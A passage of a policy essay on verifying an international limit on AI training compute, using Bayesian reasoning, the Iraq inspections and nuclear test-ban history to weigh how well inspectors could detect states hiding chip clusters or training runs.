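- The prior, which is how likely the verifier thought cheating was before the check.
- The detection rate, which is the chance that the check raises an alarm if the state is cheating.
- The false-alarm rate, which is the chance that it raises an alarm if the state is honest.

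Suppose the prior is 10 percent, the detection rate 80 percent and the false-alarm rate 5 percent. If the check finds nothing, the chance that the state is cheating is

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.02 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 2 percent

If it raises an alarm, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.08 ÷ 0.125 = 64 percent

If 1,000 states were in this position, about 100 would be cheating, and the check would catch 80 of them. It would also flag 45 of the 900 honest states. So 45 of the 125 alarms would be false, even though the check flags only one honest state in 20. An alarm like this justifies an inspection but not a public accusation.

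The answers depend heavily on the other numbers. The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

| Prior | Detection rate | Chance of cheating after a clean result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 80 percent | 2 percent | 64 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent | 18 percent |
| 50 percent | 80 percent | 17 percent | 94 percent |
| 90 percent | 80 percent | 65 percent | 99 percent |
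| 90 percent | 30 percent | 87 percent | 98 percent |

The second row describes a verifier with poor tools, such as one searching for a site too small for satellites to recognise. Finding nothing changes its estimate of the probability of cheating by less than a percentage point. A verifier that reports "no evidence of cheating" should therefore also say how likely it was to find evidence if the state had been cheating.

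Independent evidence can quickly change the probability that a state is cheating. Suppose the alarm has put that probability at 64 percent, and an engineer then reports the site. If such reports are ten times as common when a state is cheating as when it is honest, the probability rises to about 95 percent. This holds only if the engineer knows about the site first-hand. If he read about the satellite image in a newspaper, the verifier would be counting the same evidence twice.

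### Iraq in 2003

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after a four-year absence. The next month, Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages and denied having any nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that its inspectors had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

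The main point of the denial was true. The American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles of banned weapons. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. But Iraq had hidden much of the destruction from inspectors and kept poor records, so it could not prove what it had destroyed.

Iraq's past deception affected two of the numbers in Bayes' rule. Many officials began with a very high prior because Iraq had lied about its weapons until at least 1995. They also assumed a lower detection rate because they thought a state with so much practice would defeat the inspectors. Someone who was 90 percent sure that Iraq was cheating, and thought inspections had an 80 percent chance of exposing it, should still have been 65 percent sure after a clean result. If they had put that chance at 30 percent,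 they should have remained 87 percent sure.

At an 80 percent detection rate, three independent clean inspections would have reduced a 90 percent probability of concealment to about 8 percent. But sceptics could answer that every inspection was missing the same hidden places, in which case the second and third added almost no evidence.

The evidence that seemed to confirm the suspicion was weak. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets, and the IAEA agreed. A purchase that fits an innocent purpose as well as a forbidden one should hardly change the estimated probability that a state is hiding a weapons program. An Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, had described mobile biological weapons laboratories that he later admitted inventing. Kamel had told inspectors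 in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but American officials cited his defection mainly as proof of how much Iraq had hidden.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein also had a reason to leave some doubt, because he wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. A government could similarly let its rivals suspect that it had a powerful secret AI model.

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon, who have both worked on nuclear weapons policy, argue that good verification depends on avoiding worst-case thinking. They concede that this becomes harder for governments as the possible consequences grow, which is how fear of a Soviet first strike continued to shape American planning. The Iraqi case supports them, since a verifier that treats every clean result as proof of skilful hiding cannot learn anything from inspections.

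A state that had hidden chips and then given them up would, like Iraq, have trouble convincing others that it had. An agreement could help by letting governments correct their declarations without penalty for a period, and by requiring inspectors to watch the disposal of any hidden hardware. Libya, by contrast with Iraq, admitted its enrichment program and let American and British teams remove the equipment and documents in 2004, and other governments largely accepted that the program was over. The deletion of models would still be hard to verify, because copies might survive.

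### What 10,000 hidden chips could train

The verifier also has to judge how much harm a missed site could do. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, running for a year at 40 percent utilization, would perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP

The table shows how long the same cluster would take to match some well-known models. The DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from applying the approximation used for Covenant-72B to the developer's published details. The other three are Epoch AI's estimates.

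| Model | Released | Training computation | Time on the hidden cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10 days |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 4 years |

Developers rarely publish how much computation they used to train their newest models. Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of four to five each year. If that growth had continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would use roughly 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take the hidden cluster about 32 years. This extrapolation is rough because growth has not been steady. For example, Epoch AI thought GPT-5 had used less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

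A developer needs computing for experiments as well as for the final run, because researchers first have to find out which ideas work at scale. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work instead of the final runs of models it released. If a secret project similarly kept only a quarter of its computing for the final run, that run would use about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is between the amounts used for GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

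Scher notes that nobody has publicly established how far computing limits progress at the frontier, so it is unclear how much a shortage of chips would hold back secret research. He cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important algorithmic advances depends on the scale of training. A small hidden project might therefore choose the wrong methods for a large run. The shortage would matter less if the agreement allowed AI research, because the state could do most of its experiments openly on declared chips and hide only the final run.

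Running the trained model also takes chips. A model with a trillion parameters that uses all of them for each token needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. At an illustrative 10 percent utilization, 10,000 chips could produce 500,000 tokens a second, enough for 10,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each, and the chips could not train anything else at the same time. That many copies working around the clock as analysts or hackers would be very useful to an intelligence service. But a state that wanted to use the model across its economy would have to move it to declared data centers, where inspectors who re-ran a sample of the work would come across it.

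The state's gain also depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. The hidden year of training amounts to 126 times the limit in the strictest draft treaty and about an eighth of the limit in the loosest two proposals. Hidden training would therefore give the state a much larger advantage over states that obeyed the strictest treaty than over states that obeyed the loosest proposals. However, models trained before the agreement would still exist, and some of them used more computation than the hidden cluster could supply in a year. Improving one of them might let the state get ahead with less computation than training a new model. The strictest treaty limits such post-training to 10^23 FLOP, which the hidden cluster would pass in about seven hours.

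### Why the size that matters keeps shrinking

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computation. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the amount needed halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Suppose that an agreement bans runs above 10^27 FLOP because some dangerous ability first appears at that size. After three halvings, the same ability would take

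10^27 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP

The hidden cluster could do that in a year. Three halvings take two years at the central estimate, with a range of 15 months to three and a half years. After six halvings, or four years at the central estimate, about 1,240 chips could do it in a year. Satellites cannot reliably pick out a site that small.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better hardware and training over slow connections also put pressure on compute limits. A fixed FLOP limit would therefore become both harder to enforce and less protective.

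An agreement could slow this decline by restricting research and stopping companies from publishing their methods. A hidden project would then have to discover improvements itself, with few chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say analysts still need to work out how much such restrictions would slow the decline.

A limit on training computation also misses some progress. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities without a new training run by doing more computation when they answer a question. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, still defends training computation as a near-term warning sign, because a large run needs visible amounts of chips and power and produces evidence before the model is finished.

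### Would the checks be enough?

Baker and colleagues are the most hopeful about technical verification. They describe six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. If fully developed, each layer could check compliance by itself, and a state that cheated would have to defeat all six. They found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified. But they say a state could probably get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress, and that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

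AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more confident about what simple methods can do. It argues that inspectors working alongside staff at AI companies and data centers could make an unapproved run as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of air-traffic control. The comparison suits the sites where inspectors are stationed, but a state hiding a run would use a site without them.

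Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail first at hidden sites. They write that if inspectors cannot find such sites, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". Yet they don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on detection, because progress there may be harder than on securing declared chips. They also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and what should happen after someone detects a violation.

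The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and they too treat satellite images and inspections only as supplements against hidden data centers. They rely instead on tracking chips from the factory, locking chips so that they stop working if used to break the rules, and people who might talk. The hardware methods don't help with chips that the state hid before the verification system existed. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips would be a challenge, although inspectors might trace many of them afterwards.

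In the first years of an agreement, the search for hidden chips would therefore depend largely on old sales records and on insiders. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence sources count as three layers in the plan, but a strict security service could weaken all three together. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a site, together they would have an 88 percent chance. If the service silenced all three half the time, and their chances were otherwise unchanged, the combined chance would be only 44 percent. The case for six layers is strongest several years later, when most working chips have been in the registry since they left the factory.

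Daley thinks better verification technology may not bring an agreement closer. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare large training runs and let each other monitor them, mainly so that neither is taken by surprise. To confirm that a run stayed within its limit, a monitor might need to see chip inventories, network traffic and how busy the site was. That information would also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. A government that feared this would restrict access, which would leave more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement could then cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would increase the fear of spying.

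Daley says better analysis would speed up the cycle, because the software that finds a forbidden run in monitoring data can also extract secrets from that data. He proposes "filterability", which means designing each check so that the inspected state can confirm what the other side collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a capable state, and that it would not cover other intelligence sources.

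Daley's historical example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three and the United States wanted seven. If one of 50 ambiguous tremors in a year had been a test, seven inspections chosen at random would have found it 14 percent of the time, and three would have found it 6 percent. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Neither number came from a calculation of how many inspections were enough, and Daley reads both as political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

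Opponents of a full ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects similar arguments about AI, where an opponent could present every imaginable way of hiding a run as proof that no agreement is verifiable. An opponent could easily use Koopmanschap and Barten's work this way, because they cannot rule out a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they also say one would be difficult to conceal.

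Daley assumes that both governments would rather be warned than keep their progress secret. He accepts that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead would have no reason to join. Panda and McKeon likewise think politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and expect the same for AI.

Joint testing might leave less room for argument. Experts spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban before governments agreed on a treaty. Governments negotiating over AI do not have that long, so Daley proposes short rounds of tests, possibly unofficial at first, that measure what a method detects and what it leaks. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe three complementary approaches, based on human oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure monitoring. They say these vary in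 maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

"We will not prove the negative," Daley writes. He proposes instead that the parties agree in advance on how large a hidden run the verifier must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. They might, for example, require an 80 percent chance of detecting a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP within 60 days of its start. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 289 days for that run, so detection within 60 days would leave more than seven months before it finished. A cluster of 100,000 would finish in 29 days, so the verifier would have to find the cluster before it started computing.
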